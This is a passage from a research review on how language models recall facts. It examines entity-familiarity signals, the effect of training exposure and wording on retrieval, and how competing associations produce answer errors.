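Some of the contrast comes from how Cheang and colleagues labelled the errors. Every associated error lies above the average shift for correct answers and every unassociated error lies at or below it, so the first group must depend strongly on the name and the second less so. They acknowledge that the similar attention patterns follow from this. They point out that corrupting the activations at the name or at the answer position, which the labelling did not use, gives the same ranking. But corrupting a name also removes information about the subject, so this check overlaps with the original test.

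The labels may also sort errors by confidence. If a model spreads its prediction over many common first names, blocking the subject may barely change that spread. If the prediction is concentrated on one name, that name's probability can fall further. The output distributions were more concentrated for correct answers and associated errors than for unassociated errors, and the answer's probability did not help distinguish correct answers from associated errors.

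The norms and page views are better evidence because neither was used in the labelling. But Cheang and colleagues averaged the norm over all the tokens of a name, so part of the 5% difference could come from rare names splitting into more tokens. Comparing names with the same number of tokens would settle this.

Popularity also doesn't explain many of the errors. Even in the highest popularity bin, unassociated errors outnumber associated ones by more than two to one. Some of these people may have appeared often in the training data without the model learning who their mothers were. If a probe could separate such errors from correct answers when the people appeared nearly equally often in training, it would be detecting more than familiarity with the name.

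An AUROC near 0.5 for page views shows only that neither group tends to be more popular. The groups could still differ in how widely their page views vary. The paper gives two sets of results for Mistral, with page-view AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.57 on associated errors, so the groups may be less evenly matched in popularity for that model.

More importantly, page views measure how often people look someone up, not how often the name appeared in a model's training data. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) reports how often samples of real and invented entities appear in the Pile, a public collection of training text. The median real entity appeared between 112 and 1,989 times, depending on the relation, compared with zero to two times for invented ones. Page views can also keep rising after recognition has levelled off. The three commercial models that Wang and Song tested readily recognised even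 the least-viewed third of the public figures in the study.

Fame also does not raise exposure to every fact equally. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measured prominence by an entity's links to different language editions of Wikipedia, which correlated at only 0.50 with how well models recognised the entity. Prominence improved knowledge of names much more than knowledge of dates. The paper attributes this to texts mentioning a famous bridge thousands of times but rarely giving its opening year. So even if page views hold exposure to the entity constant, exposure to the fact can still vary in the associated-error comparison.

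### Recognising a name without answering correctly

If familiarity and knowledge are different, a model should sometimes be familiar with an entity it knows little about. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, looked for this in four Polish models with 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters. He asked them to describe athletes, cities, writers and musicians in one sentence. Each group had 42 famous entities, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones.

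One of his measures was the inverse participation ratio, which shows how concentrated an MLP's activity is. If aᵢ is the activation of neuron i, then

pᵢ = aᵢ² / Σ aⱼ² and ratio = Σ pᵢ².

The ratio is 1 if a single neuron has all the activity and 1/n if n neurons share it equally. Brzezinka also computed the entropy of the values pᵢ. He took both measures at the last token of the question, some way after the name, to reduce the effect of unusual spelling, and reported the better measure at its best layer.

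He also had a language model grade five answers about each famous athlete. The strict standard required all five to be factually correct. The lenient standard also required all five to pass, but allowed harmless omissions and answers cut off by the length limit.

| Model size | AUROC, famous vs invented | AUROC, obscure vs invented | Famous athletes correct, strict | Famous athletes correct, lenient |
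|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 0.74 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 0.82 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 0.81 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

Even the smallest model distinguished famous names from invented ones almost perfectly, although it never gave five fully correct answers about a famous athlete. Larger models gave far more correct answers, but the familiarity signal could hardly improve. The result also holds without invented names, since famous and obscure real athletes separated at 0.97 or better in every model.

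This does not show familiarity without any knowledge. A small model might correctly call Robert Lewandowski a footballer and then add a championship he never won, and that answer would fail both standards. When Brzezinka required only three of the five answers to pass the lenient test, the smallest model succeeded for 19 of the 42 athletes. The familiarity signal may therefore accompany knowledge of a few basic facts, such as a person's sport.

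Within the famous group, the signal was a poor guide to correctness. In the largest model, a probe separated wrong from right answers at 0.93, but only nine athletes were in the wrong group. In the smallest model, under the three-of-five rule, the groups were nearly equal in size and the probe reached 0.58. A probe trained on randomly shuffled labels had scored 0.68, because picking the best result from many layers produces some high scores by chance. With so few athletes, the probes could easily miss a real but modest signal of correctness.

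If the models were equally unfamiliar with the obscure and invented names, a pure familiarity signal would give 0.5. The smallest model's 0.70 could be a chance result of searching for the best layer, but trained probes reached between 0.82 and 0.91 across the four models. Either some of the obscure athletes appeared in the models' training data, or the invented names had detectable oddities. Invented names may therefore be distinguishable from rare real ones before any facts about them are injected. A researcher who compares injected facts with real unknown ones could mistake this difference for an effect of training.

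### Does the signal rise gradually with exposure?

*Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) examines the range of familiarity between famous and invented names. Brzezinka collected 1,200 real Polish entities, divided into ten equal groups by page views, and 240 invented ones. He trained probes to tell the three most popular groups from the invented names, then checked whether the probe's score rose with page views among all the real entities.

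In the 11-billion-parameter Bielik model, the probe's scores rose with an entity's popularity, with a rank correlation of 0.57. In the Gemma-4 and Qwen3 models, which do not specialise in Polish, the correlation was never above 0.11, even though the largest model of each family still separated real from invented names well. Page views on the Polish Wikipedia are probably a poor guide to how often Polish names appeared in these models' training data. The probe's training also favours a correlation with popularity, since its positive examples were the most popular entities, but this applies to every model and so cannot explain why only some show a strong correlation.

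The closest thing to an experiment on exposure is a comparison of models before and after further training on Polish text. The correlation between the signal and popularity rose from 0.10 to 0.28 in a model based on Mistral-NeMo and from 0.19 to 0.36 in one based on Llama-3.1. The architecture and tokenizer can't explain the rise, because they stayed the same within each pair. However, the comparison did not control how many times each entity was mentioned, and the later versions had also had their own instruction tuning. The results show that the training made the signal follow popularity more closely, but not how many mentions it takes to make a name familiar.

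The probe's score also helped predict errors after Brzezinka controlled for page views and entity type, in both models for which he reports this test. The score may carry information about what the model knows. It could equally predict errors because it measures exposure better than page views do, and more exposure brings more knowledge.

Steering suggests that the signal affects whether the model answers more than it affects what the model can recall. Brzezinka computed a familiarity direction in Gemma-4-12B by subtracting the average activation for obscure and invented athletes from the average for famous ones. Pushing activations away from familiarity raised refusals about famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing them towards familiarity cut refusals about obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, but the model then made up fluent biographies. He estimated the direction from the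 same athletes on whom he tested it and applied it throughout each answer, so the experiment does not show that this signal normally determines whether the model answers.

### The missing test on injected entities

No published experiment appears to have measured these familiarity signals on invented entities that occurred a set number of times in a model's training data. The evidence that the signals reflect exposure is therefore still observational. Steering experiments show that the signals can change a model's behaviour, but not how they arise in training.

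In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained a probe on a model's subject representations to predict how many common questions about an entity the model answers correctly. When fine-tuning changed what the model knew, the probe's predictions changed accordingly. But fine-tuning on facts about someone also repeats that person's name, so the probe could have been responding to the change in knowledge or to the model's greater familiarity with the name.

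The other, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, taught a model which countries a set of invented places belong to. Before training, some of the names already produced activations much like those of real cities. After 10,000 injected facts, the model had forgotten more of its earlier knowledge when this resemblance was stronger. The experiment controlled both the names and the facts, but it measured forgetting rather than familiarity.

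A direct test would vary mentions of the name separately from statements of the fact. An experimenter could randomly assign invented people to 20 or 200 mentions and, within each group, state the birthplace ten times for half of the people. The other sentences must not hint at a birthplace. If the signals mark familiarity, the norm and the known-entity direction should be stronger at 200 mentions than at 20, and should hardly depend on whether the text gave a birthplace. If, at the same total number of mentions, they also rise when the birthplace is present, they must carry some information about the fact.

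## The view that a learned fact can lack a route to it

A model may fail to answer a question about a familiar person even though it has learned the answer, because the question differs too much from the training text that stated the fact. If this happens often, many facts that experimenters label unknown are stored in the model, and some of the internal differences between known and unknown facts result from how closely the question matches the training text. Experiments with invented facts can test this by varying the wording of the statements of a fact while keeping their number constant, or by varying how much the model is trained on questions about other facts.

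### Biographies that a model can recite but not use

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, with one sentence for each of six attributes. In the basic version, each person has one biography. Its sentences always come in the same order, and only the first uses the person's name, while the rest use pronouns. They trained a model with 124 million parameters from scratch on this text. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half the people, which gave it practice with the question format, and tested it on the same questions about the other half.

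The model predicted the first token of each value with over 99% accuracy when reading a biography, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A model more than five times larger also failed, although it had seen each biography 1,350 times. Changing the text of the biographies made a large difference.

| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Test questions answered correctly |
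|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, all in the standard order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Allen-Zhu and Li kept the training settings the same for all versions. If that includes the number of training steps, a person with five biographies appeared in training about as often as a person with one, and each of the five texts appeared a fifth as often as a single biography would. Fact exposure would then be roughly equal throughout the table. They also replaced the pronouns with the full name, which helped too. But the name then appears six times in a biography instead of once, so this change alters entity exposure as well as wording.

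The researchers trained linear probes on the model's final-layer activations at several points in a biography to find out where it stores each attribute. When the training data had one biography per person, probes identified the employer about 2% of the time, compared with 1.5% for always guessing the most common employer. Accuracy jumped to almost 100% only at the token just before the employer. When each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences shuffled, probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly near the start of the biography, before any of the values had appeared.

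The model trained on fixed text seems to have learned that someone born on 2 October 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta. It can use this association while reciting the biography, but a question supplies only the name. The birth date, which comes directly after the name, was the only attribute that did fairly well in the basic version, at 33%. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained probes on the name alone, and the accuracy of these probes closely followed the accuracy on questions across versions of the corpus.

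This model has linked the employer to a long stretch of text and hardly at all to the person, so it is slightly misleading to say that the model learned the fact but lacks a route to it. In Geva and colleagues' three steps, the failure comes in the first, because the subject representation never acquires the attribute. Two facts with the same fact exposure can therefore have very different subject representations if the surrounding text differs.

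In another experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 people, whom they call celebrities, to the training data, with five shuffled wordings each. They then fine-tuned the model only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people, whose biographies had not changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Probing again showed that the original people's attributes had moved to their names. Adding ordinary text instead of the celebrities did not have this effect. Varied text about some people apparently teaches the model to store facts under names in general, so recall of facts about one person depends on more than the number of statements and wordings about that person.

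### Mixing questions with the biographies

Training on questions can have a similar effect if it comes early enough. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half the people in pretraining alongside the biographies, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even though each person's biography had only one wording. Questions made up about four-fifths of the training entries, far more than in ordinary pretraining. The model first learned facts from the questions and later connected them with the biographies.

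*Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, which has not been peer reviewed, compares this mixed training with two-stage training in Llama-3.2-3B, a model that had already gone through ordinary pretraining. Each invented person has one biography. Both versions could reproduce at least 97% of the biographical facts. On questions about people who had no questions in the training data, the mixed version scored 74.7% and the two-stage version 35.9%.

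The gap depended on an attribute's place in the biography. The scores were 89.0% and 78.9% for birth dates, which came first, and 64.8% and 16.4% for employers, which came fifth. One would expect this if the two-stage model had linked later attributes to the sentences before them.

Probes gave more direct evidence. The paper trained one linear probe to read a person's job from activations on questions, then applied it to activations on biographies. In the two-stage model, accuracy changed considerably when the biography was complete, but by less than 10 percentage points when only the sentence about the job remained. The long text before the fact therefore seems to matter more than the difference between a statement and a question. However, exposure to the facts may have differed somewhat between the two schedules, because two-stage training took 6,820 updates on biographies and 400 on questions,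 while mixed training took 10,571 in total.

### Changing the templates at equal frequency

In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) controlled frequency more strictly by using arbitrary tokens instead of real language. Each of their 100 facts is a pair of tokens. A template is a random process that generates filler tokens and leaves two slots, one for each half of the pair. They used ten templates and chose how many of them each fact appears in, from one to nine. Whatever number they chose, every fact and every template occurs about equally often, so only the combinations of facts and templates change.

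The models all had four layers, and all eventually recalled the facts perfectly in the templates where they had seen them. When the slots' positions varied between templates, models that had seen each fact in only one or two templates failed badly in new ones, and longer training didn't help. When only the filler varied, seeing few templates only slowed learning slightly. Narrow wording is therefore most harmful when it leaves the model unable to locate the fact in the text.

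Models trained with the most templates per fact also learned more slowly. After 3,000 training steps, they were behind models with an intermediate number, and they caught up only with more training. Researchers who stopped training early could easily conclude that varied wording hurts recall.

Behnia and colleagues then tested which part of the low-variety models was at fault. They froze everything except the last layer, the unembedding, which turns the final vector into a score for each token, and retrained that layer on varied data. Recall in new templates barely improved. In the opposite test, they kept the internal features of a model trained on varied data and trained a new unembedding on low-variety data, and recall was perfect. The low-variety models had therefore failed to form suitable features, much as the single-wording models had failed to attach employers to names.

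*Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (Xu and Chen, 2025) gives a mathematical account of when fine-tuning on some facts makes others accessible. In the paper's simplified model, pretraining teaches the network to produce an answer when it reads a name together with a relation phrase, such as "was born in" or "hails from". Fine-tuning on questions teaches it to treat the question format as a substitute for those phrases. The substitution works for facts outside the fine-tuning set only if the fine-tuning facts cover enough of the phrases used in pretraining.

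Suppose pretraining draws on 1,000 phrases and states each fact with five of them. Fine-tuning on 50 facts then covers at most 250 phrases. The model may be unable to recall a fact it learned only through the remaining phrases, even though the network stores it. Xu and Chen prove their results for a single layer and report that experiments with GPT-2 and a Llama model follow the predicted trends.

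This could explain why questions about celebrities help with other people, since the celebrities' biographies contain many phrases, but it is unlikely to explain the 9.7% result. Allen-Zhu and Li's corpus has only about 50 templates per attribute, and the fine-tuning set covers 50,000 people, so that set must include nearly every template. The model failed there because it had learned to chain from one attribute to the next, and the theory's short sentences contain no other attributes to chain from.

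### Identical training on the same new facts

None of these experiments shows that a model can store a fact properly under its subject and still fail to retrieve it. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, come much closer to showing this by giving two models identical training on the tested facts. They used Pythia-410M, a small model with ordinary pretraining, and 2,000 invented country-capital pairs.

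In the first stage, both models trained on the same 1,000 pairs. One model's training text contained only statements of the form "The capital of A is B." The other's also included the pairs in four other forms: a label and value ("Capital of A: B."), a question with its answer, a dialogue, and an instruction to name the capital. Both texts had the same number of tokens.

In the second stage, both models trained on the other 1,000 pairs, all written as plain statements. For each random seed, the two models' training texts were identical. Each fact appeared about eleven times. Jang and colleagues then tested 300 of these facts with eight prompts, counting an answer as correct if the model's most likely continuation began with the capital's full name. The table gives averages over eight seeds.

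| Prompt | First stage with statements only | First stage with five forms |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 99.5% | 99.7% |
| I know that the capital of X is | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 89.5% | 80.1% |
| The capital city of X is | 88.5% | 88.5% |
| X's capital is | 3.9% | 16.5% |
| X capital: | 0.0% | 22.7% |
| - Capital of X: | 0.0% | 97.7% |
| The capital of X: | 2.4% | 99.3% |

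The experiment holds constant entity exposure, fact exposure, and the wording and order of the statements. Only form exposure differs, and only through examples about other countries. Whether the model "knows" a capital depends almost entirely on the prompt. An experimenter testing the statement-only model with the list prompt, "- Capital of X:", would call all 300 facts unknown, but would call nearly all of them known if the prompt used the training wording.

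The successes are less general than they may look. Neither model trained on the list prompt, but that prompt is just the label-and-value form with a dash in front. The two prompts that share no pair of adjacent tokens with the first-stage forms, "X's capital is" and "X capital:", improved far less. The five-form model has learned to handle prompts that end like its training prompts, but it can't reliably answer a question regardless of phrasing.

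The end of the prompt matters for the statement-only model too. Jang and colleagues wrote sixteen prompts and counted how many tokens each one shared, just before the answer, with the end of "The capital of X is". Average accuracy was 2% with one matching token, 42% with two, 59% with three and 97% with four. Changing the colon of the list prompt to "is" raised accuracy from 0% to 94.8%. Putting an unrelated 30-token passage before the prompt made little difference. The long biographies caused trouble because their earlier sentences helped to predict the answer, whereas an unrelated passage doesn't.

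The five-form model learned something in the first stage that is not specific to capitals. When the first stage used currencies, accuracy on the list prompt still reached 90.0%. When the first stage paired every country with another country's capital, accuracy was 63.9%, so even false statements helped. These two training sets differed in size from the main one, so the exact ranking means little.

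The model can also get this practice in the second stage, from other facts. Writing 5% of the new facts in the five forms raised accuracy on the remaining facts from 0% to 38.1% on the list prompt, while writing 5% as reworded statements raised it to only 0.3%. Varied wording, which helped so much in the biographies, may help a model attach a fact to its subject without teaching it to respond to a colon.

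### Did the failing model learn the facts less well?

One objection is that the statement-only model learned the capitals more weakly, which might be enough for the familiar wording but not for anything harder. Accuracies of 99.5% and 99.7% do not rule this out, because both are so close to the maximum that a difference in strength might not show.

Jang and colleagues therefore compared two continuous measures in the training wording. The loss on the first token of the correct capital differed by 0.043 nats, a relative difference of about 4% in the token's probability. The margin between the correct capital and the strongest wrong answer differed by 0.24. Both confidence intervals include zero. With eight seeds, this does not establish that the facts were equally strong, but differences this small could hardly explain a fall from 97.7% to zero.

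Strengthening the memory by training the statement-only model on the new facts for four times as long did not help either. Accuracy on the list prompt stayed at 0% in every seed. The strongest answer to the objection is that the same model, with the same memory, succeeds when the experimenter changes the end of the prompt or intervenes inside the model.

### Patching the context state

Jang and colleagues call the activation immediately before the answer the context state. This is the activation at "is" in the training wording and at the colon in the list prompt. They copied the context state from "The capital of X is" into a run on "- Capital of X:", and held it there while the model wrote its answer. At layer 4, this raised the statement-only model's accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. Copying in the opposite direction cut accuracy in the training wording from 99.7% to 2.3%.

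Two controls narrow down the explanation. A random vector of the same length restored nothing, so disturbing the colon's activation is not enough. Copying the activation at the last token of the country's name also restored nothing at any layer from 0 to 6, so the subject representation in the failing run was apparently already good enough.

They also copied context states from other sentences.

| Source of the copied state | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
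|---|---|---|---|
| Capital prompt, same country | 94.8% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Capital prompt, another country | 94.8% | 95.1% | 70.1% |
| Currency prompt | 94.8% | 94.6% | 75.7% |
| Population prompt | 94.8% | 92.8% | 73.5% |
| "The weather today is" | 94.8% | 73.4% | 1.8% |
| Random vector | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The most informative results come from using a context state from a different country. That state cannot carry the right capital for this country, yet the model still produced the right capital, so it must have retrieved the answer from elsewhere in the prompt, presumably from the country's name. In this model, then, the fact is available but extraction fails, whereas in the single-wording biographies the attribute never reached the name.

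Part of the patching result may come simply from changing the last word of the prompt. At layer 0, no processing has taken place, so copying the state is the same as replacing the colon with "is". At layer 4, a state from a sentence about the weather still restores 73.4%, so most of the effect there may also come from that one word. The state doesn't need to come from a prompt that names a country until layer 6. By then it must contain something more specific than the last word, but still not the particular fact or even the particular relation.

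Much of the effect lies along a single direction. Jang and colleagues computed this direction by subtracting the context state of "The value of X:" from that of "The value of X is". Neither prompt mentions capitals or any other real relation. Adding the direction to the context state of the list prompt raised accuracy from 0% to 92.1%. A direction computed the same way from birth years worked almost as well for capitals.

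These findings make it harder to find an internal sign of missing knowledge. If an experimenter labelled facts as known or unknown by the model's answers to the list prompt, a probe at the answer position could separate failures on that prompt from successes on another by detecting the colon. The probe would score well even though the model contained the facts. A probe on the country's name might find no difference, since the name's activation did not prevent recall.

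### Changing the context state during training

Patching shows that the context state controls retrieval after training. To test whether it also matters during training, Jang and colleagues first compared the states that the training wording and the list prompt produce for the same new fact. The two states diverged in the later layers of the statement-only model but stayed much more similar in the five-form model. Practice with several forms may therefore have led the model to store new facts in a way that let other prompts retrieve them.

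They tested this by intervening in the second stage. Starting from the statement-only model, they trained on the same sentences as before, but added a vector to the context state at layer 4 just before each capital. They computed the vector from first-stage facts, and it moved the state towards the one that another form, such as the list prompt, would have produced. After training, they removed the intervention and tested the model normally.

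The shift raised accuracy on "The capital of X:" from 2.4% to 94.3%, compared with 10.0% after random shifts of the same size. Accuracy in the training wording did not change. In Pythia-1.4B, the shift raised accuracy from 26.6% to 90.4%. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it raised accuracy from 48.2% to 99.3%, but a random shift reached 72.2%, so much of the gain in that model may come from changing the state in any way.

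This is good evidence that a model's internal state when it learns a fact affects which prompts later retrieve it. Again, the test prompt was new but not very different, since it ends in a colon, like all the forms used to build the shift.

The models in these experiments have at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the facts fit short, regular sentences. The size of the effect also depends on what a model learned in pretraining. After training on statements only, Pythia-410M scored 0% on the list prompt, Llama-3.2-1B 4.8% and Qwen2.5-1.5B 60.3%. Removing the single direction from the patch still left the Qwen model at 94.4% accuracy, so it seems to have other ways of handling the prompt. A large model trained on many lists and tables may rarely fail for this reason.

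### Recognising an answer without producing it

Some tests ask a model only to judge a supplied answer. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, compared this with producing the answer. They invented 150 facts, such as a drug that cures a made-up disease, and wrote ten training sentences for each. They fine-tuned eight models from four families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and tested them after every pass through the data. The fine-tuning data contained only statements, so it included neither kind of question.

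The model had to name the drug in the generation task and say whether a given drug cures the disease in the verification task. The verification score was the average of the rates at which it accepted the correct drug and rejected a wrong one. All eight models learned to verify before they learned to generate, and at some points verification was well above chance while generation was still close to zero. This gap usually closed with more training, but in the smallest Phi model it lasted to the end. The training loss fell steadily while the gap opened and closed, so the gap could not be detected from the loss.

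When Davidson and colleagues continued training on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to generate the original answers much faster than the ability to verify them. A fact that a model can no longer generate may therefore still influence its judgements. Models trained longer on the original facts kept the ability to verify them for longer.

Both tests concern the same fact in the same model, so exposure to the fact is the same. But weak learning explains the gap between their results better than it explains Jang and colleagues' result. Verification is a choice between yes and no, whereas generation requires the model to produce an unfamiliar name token by token. A faint association between the drug and the disease could be enough to choose correctly but too weak to produce the name. The plausibility of the wrong answers also matters, because a model can reject an implausible one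 without having learned the fact.

Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern for real facts in commercial models. GPT 5.4 gave the right score half the time when asked about basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time. These percentages are not directly comparable, because a guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question but almost never when the model has to supply the score. Supplying the right score 50% of the time may therefore reflect as much knowledge as averaging 84% on the yes-or-no questions.

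### Facts from Wikipedia in large models

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides the most extensive evidence from natural facts. It tests 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, with ten questions per fact and eight answers to each question. Since most of these models are closed, it defines storage by behaviour. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it can usually supply the missing item after reading the original Wikipedia text up to that point, typically about 100 words. Passing either of two versions of this test is enough. A model counts as knowing the fact if it can usually answer all four ordinary questions about it. Two ask for the item that comes later in the text, and two ask in reverse for the item that comes first.

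GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26% to 34%. Letting a model write out intermediate thoughts before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the facts it had encoded but could not directly recall, and at most about 20% of the facts it had not encoded. None of the facts requires several steps of reasoning, so the extra text probably helps the model find an answer it has stored. This would be similar to the case of the invented capitals, except that the model itself supplies the better context.

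The definitions account for some of the gap between encoded and known facts. A fact needs to pass only one of two tests to count as encoded, but all four to count as known. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, it would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts and know 0.9⁴ = 66% of them, even though the tests were equally hard. Real results on the same fact are not independent, so the definitions create a smaller gap than this. The original text may also contain clues that help the model infer the answer.

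Comparing different kinds of question about the same fact is safer, because differences in exposure to the fact cannot explain the result. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when the question ran in the same direction as the text and 74% when it ran in reverse. With multiple-choice answers, reverse questions were no harder for any of the 13 models and easier for nine. The model seems to have stored the connection but can produce the answer reliably in only one direction.

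Calderon and colleagues compared questions that stayed close to the Wikipedia text with more natural versions and found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests. This need not contradict the experiment with invented capitals, because the two studies varied different things. Both wordings here were complete questions, a form common in the training of commercial models. The statement-only model was trained on its new capitals in just one form and then tested with prompts that ended differently. Jang and colleagues also expected larger models and instruction tuning to change the effect.

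Rare facts are harder for a model to recall even when it has encoded them. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least viewed fifth, but it directly recalled only 84.6% and 63.3% of those encoded facts. Rare facts have probably also appeared in fewer wordings and fewer kinds of text, and page views can't be used to separate the effect of this lower variety from the effect of lower frequency.

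## The view that errors come from competing associations

A model may have stored a fact and still give a different answer because that answer scores higher. Suppose the training text contains 20 statements that a conductor called Tomas Ferring was born in Bergen, but mentions him 300 times together with Vienna, where he works. If the model names Vienna as his birthplace, its recall may be working in the usual way. Information about several cities reaches the position where the model produces its answer, and the model outputs the highest-scoring city. If Vienna had appeared with his name only twice, the same 20 statements might have been enough for the model to answer Bergen.

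On this view, how often a fact appears in training matters mainly relative to how often competing statements appear. The associated errors that Cheang and colleagues found in real data fit this account, but testing it requires controlling both the true statements and the competing ones.

### Errors rise with the ratio of two patterns

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, trained models from scratch on sequences of randomly chosen tokens. The sequences formed two sets, one common and one rare, which shared some tokens, and the tokens that differed determined the answer. Similarly, in English, "Happy New" leads to "Year" but "Happy Groundhog" leads to "Day". The ratio of common to rare sequences, P = m/n, ranged from 2 to 100.

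They measured how often the model gave the common answer to the rare prompt, divided by how often it gave that answer to the common prompt, where it was correct. This relative error rate R followed

R = α log(P / P₀),

where α and P₀ are constants. Going from 2:1 to 20:1 therefore adds as much to the error rate as going from 10:1 to 100:1.

Errors also became more common as the shared text grew longer relative to the tokens that distinguish the two prompts. For example, when Zhang and colleagues asked a Qwen model for a famous African researcher in machine learning, it named Yoshua Bengio, apparently because the words "machine learning" influenced its answer more than "African" did.

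They argue that a model can get even a fact that is not rare wrong when a competing fact is more common. But m/n can rise either because the rival appears more often or because the fact appears less often, and only the first isolates the effect of competition. Their mathematical analysis does hold n fixed, and it shows that the model generalises the common pattern better as m grows. They think this is why the pattern spreads to prompts where it is wrong.

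### The odds of the right answer

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Wrong Key Wins*, express the competition as a formula. They assume that a question activates learned associations, which they call keys, and that each key leads to an answer. The key kᵣ leads to the right answer yᵣ, and k_w leads to the wrong answer y_w. If x is the question and z is the rest of the prompt, then

P(yᵣ | z, x) / P(y_w | z, x) ∝ [π(kᵣ) / π(k_w)] × [P(x | kᵣ) / P(x | k_w)].

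The first ratio is the prior term, which compares how common the two keys were in pretraining. The second is the query-association term, which compares how strongly the question is associated with each key. Suppose the wrong key was four times as common, but the question is three times as strongly associated with the right key. Taking the constant of proportionality as 1, the odds of the right answer are ¼ × 3 = ¾, so the wrong answer is more likely. Doubling the frequency of both keys would not change these odds.

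Bayes' rule gives the general form, but linking it to training data requires assuming that the rest of the prompt favours neither key and that the question's association with each key matches how often the question and that key occurred together in pretraining. The derivation also assumes that only these two keys matter and that each almost always produces its answer. A model may have no reliable key for a fact that appeared only once or twice in training, so the formula applies to competition between facts that the model has already learned.

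### Fifty mirrored pairs of invented people

To test whether training frequency shifts the balance, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people. Each person appears in 40 training sentences. If one pair is Ada and Ben, and two institutions are Brandt and Falk, Ada's sentences link her to Brandt twice and to Falk between 2 and 28 times. For Ben, the institutions are swapped. The remaining sentences state a neutral fact. The number of stronger links, from 2 to 28, is 40 × (0.05 + 0.65d), where the dose d takes five values from 0 to 1.

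The test prompt contains short biographies of both people and a question that only Ada fits. The question also mentions either Brandt or Falk, and that institution appears in both biographies, so it gives no reason to prefer either person. Tong and colleagues calculated the average log probability per token of Ben's name minus that of Ada's. They then subtracted the result for Falk from the result for Brandt. A positive difference means that mentioning Brandt, which was linked more often with Ben in training, pushes the model towards Ben.

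With mirroring, both people appear in 40 sentences at every dose, each person has one strong link and one weak one, and the two institutions are equally common within the pair. The effect therefore cannot come from one name or institution being more familiar. Subtracting the two results removes any general bias toward Ben's name.

For every dose and random seed, the researchers reloaded the original model and trained only its last four transformer blocks (layers of attention and MLP) and the final normalisation layer. They used three models with about 3 billion parameters each. The table gives averages over three seeds.

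| Model | d = 0 | d = 0.25 | d = 0.5 | d = 0.75 | d = 1 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 | 0.221 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 | 0.054 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 | 0.531 |

The slope was positive in all nine combinations of model and seed, but its size varied greatly. If both names had four tokens, switching from Falk to Brandt at the highest dose would multiply the odds of Ben's name by about 2.5 in Qwen, 1.3 in Llama and 9.5 in Ministral.

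This is good causal evidence that relative exposure can shift a model's preference while entity exposure stays the same. However, Tong and colleagues measured the model's preference between two candidates, not the internal activity behind it. The prompt supplies both biographies, so the model does not have to recall the facts from training. The researchers also trained only the last four blocks, so the experiment cannot show where competition arises in ordinary pretraining, when the early layers can change too.

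The experiment supports the combined effect of the prior term and the query-association term but doesn't separate them. Tong and colleagues present the result as a test of the prior term. However, the number of sentences about each person is fixed, and the dose changes how often that person appears with the institution in the question, which could equally be described as a change in the query-association term.

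### Strong associations in correct answers

If a strong association were a sign of error, it should be rarer in correct answers. Tong and colleagues tested this on ScientistQA, a set of questions asking a model to choose between two scientists. They used questions for which Llama-3.1-8B had shown the relevant knowledge in a separate test. In each question, they replaced the input vectors of a keyword, such as the name of an award, with an average vector and measured how much the model's preference changed.

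The average shift was 0.45 for the 454 wrong answers and 0.50 for the 612 correct ones. Replacing unrelated words of the same length produced a shift of less than 0.04. When asked to describe each scientist freely, the model mentioned the keyword more often for the scientist whose profile had supplied it. The difference was 34 percentage points for questions it had answered wrongly and 32 points for those it had answered correctly. Neither measure of strength distinguishes errors from correct answers.

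Conflict between keywords predicted errors somewhat better. In questions the model got wrong, 19.3% of keyword pairs pushed strongly in opposite directions, compared with 13.7% in questions it got right. For 91 errors with a clear conflict, suppressing the keyword that favoured the wrong scientist raised the frequency of the right answer from 37.9% to 52.4%. Suppressing the keyword that favoured the right scientist lowered it to 15.4%. These opposite effects are the paper's strongest evidence that rival associations contribute to real errors.

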